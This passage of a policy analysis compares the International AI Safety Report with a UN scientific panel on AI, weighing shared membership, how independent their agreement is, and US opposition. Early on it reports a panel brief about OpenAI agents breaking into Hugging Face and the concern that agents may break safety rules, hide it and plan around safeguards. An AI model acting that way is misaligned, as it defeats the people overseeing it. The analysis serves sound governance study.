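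The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and examines the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had warned could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

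The panel drew two lessons from the incident. The simpler is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying is that today's training may give agents goals of their own, and that these agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. If so, better security around an agent may not be enough, because a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

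The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Report's 2026 edition sets a higher bar, requiring that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. An incident that people eventually stop could meet the first definition but not the second. Officials who read both could easily miss the difference, especially as the same person chaired the work on each.

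The panel published the brief about two months after the incident as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### The two bodies compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A statement by the UK as host of the 2023 summit | A General Assembly resolution, open to review from September 2027 |
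| Selection of members | Bengio chooses writers and senior advisers; 29 countries and three international bodies nominate the advisory panel | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Final say on the text | Bengio | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
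| Government approval | None | None |
| Speed | Two full editions a year apart, with two Key Updates between them | A report every year, with briefs in between |
| Host | UK AI Security Institute, with Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with staff from other UN bodies |
| Money | Largely the British government | Voluntary contributions and existing UN staff |

The UN Panel has a stronger mandate and a fairer way of choosing members, while the Report has more experience, more people to draft and review each edition, and a rule about who decides when they disagree. Both now aim to publish about once a year, so they differ less in speed than one might expect when one is a UN body, and less than Pouget and Dennis envisaged.

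The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. If a third edition of the Report came out before the Geneva summit, Bengio could be responsible for two major assessments for much the same readers within about a month.

### Whether two reports with one chair count as two

Policy experts already treat the two reports as supporting each other. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July 2026 Brookings Institution forum, participants thought that international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because both reports raise issues such as biosecurity, cyberattacks and labour market disruption.

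This agreement is stronger evidence if the reports are more independent of each other. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a panel would endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the reader's estimate to 80%. A second endorsement from a fully independent panel raises it to about 94%, but if the second panel just follows the first, the estimate should stay at 80%.

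The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel share people and ideas. The UN Panel's members include Bengio and four others who have had roles in the Report. Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the Report's advisory panel, Hoda Heidari was one of the writers of the 2025 edition, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf have been senior advisers. The UN Panel's preliminary report also describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", a term from the Report.

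On the other hand, Bengio has much less power on the UN Panel, where he is one of 40 members and shares the chair with Ressa, than he has over the Report, where he has the last word. Most of the other Panel members had no prominent role in the Report and could have refused to go along with him, so their agreement carries some weight. Ressa may not differ much from him in general outlook, though. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes her as saying that the risks are "too high" on the current path.

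Bengio's public advocacy makes the problem worse. Two days after the brief came out, he published *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in which he said that AI companies offered "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit. He may be right, and if he believes this he has good reason to say it. But a sceptic who hears the same warning from the Report, the UN Panel and Bengio himself could reasonably count it as little more than one opinion.

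Even with different chairs, the reports would not be fully independent, because both summarise the same research, much of it by AI companies and a few evaluators. A new chair for the third edition would therefore solve only part of the problem, but that part is the easiest for the organisers to fix. With a new chair, the Report would lose some of the prestige that Bengio brings.

### The American position

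The United States let the resolution on the UN Panel pass by consensus in August 2025, but it demanded a recorded vote on the members six months later. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries didn't vote. The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Inquirer, the United States also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

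The last objection is odd because the panel has no authority and can't make rules or even recommend them. The United States may worry that a shared account of the risks will later become the basis for regulation, which is plausible because the panel's purpose is to inform governments.

The United States remains partly engaged. It took part in the Geneva dialogue at working level, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats and deepfakes could have benefits. But he called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

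American opposition can't stop either body from publishing. The UN Panel has two American members, and because they serve in a personal capacity, the US government can't simply recall them. The Report, by contrast, lost its American panel member before the 2026 edition, which the United States declined to back. But American opposition limits the influence of both in a similar way, because most of the companies whose models they assess are American, and findings that the US government ignores are less likely to change what those companies do.

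Moving the Report to the UN would give it a firmer mandate but would probably rule out American support under the current administration. American officials might accept the network of safety institutes as a host because it is more technical, but China is not a member. Keeping the secretariat in Britain avoids both problems for now, which may be one reason nobody has found the Report a new host.
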